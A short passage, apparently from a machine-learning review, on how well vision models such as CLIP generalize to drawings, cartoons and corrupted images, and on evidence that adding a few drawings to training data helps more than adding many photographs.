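Terra Incognita and the quick drawings in DomainNet fit the same pattern. Kim and colleagues also note that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy drops sharply as image corruption gets worse. It is therefore useful for a developer to know whether a new kind of picture is common on the web, which the PACS average does not show.

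When web-scale data contains few images of a given kind, adding a modest number of them may make up for the shortage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions step by step to training sets of natural images. Networks that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Training on photographs evidently produces features that are useful for drawings, but adding a few drawings improved accuracy on drawings more than adding a far larger number of photographs. This supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's advice to label some cartoons.
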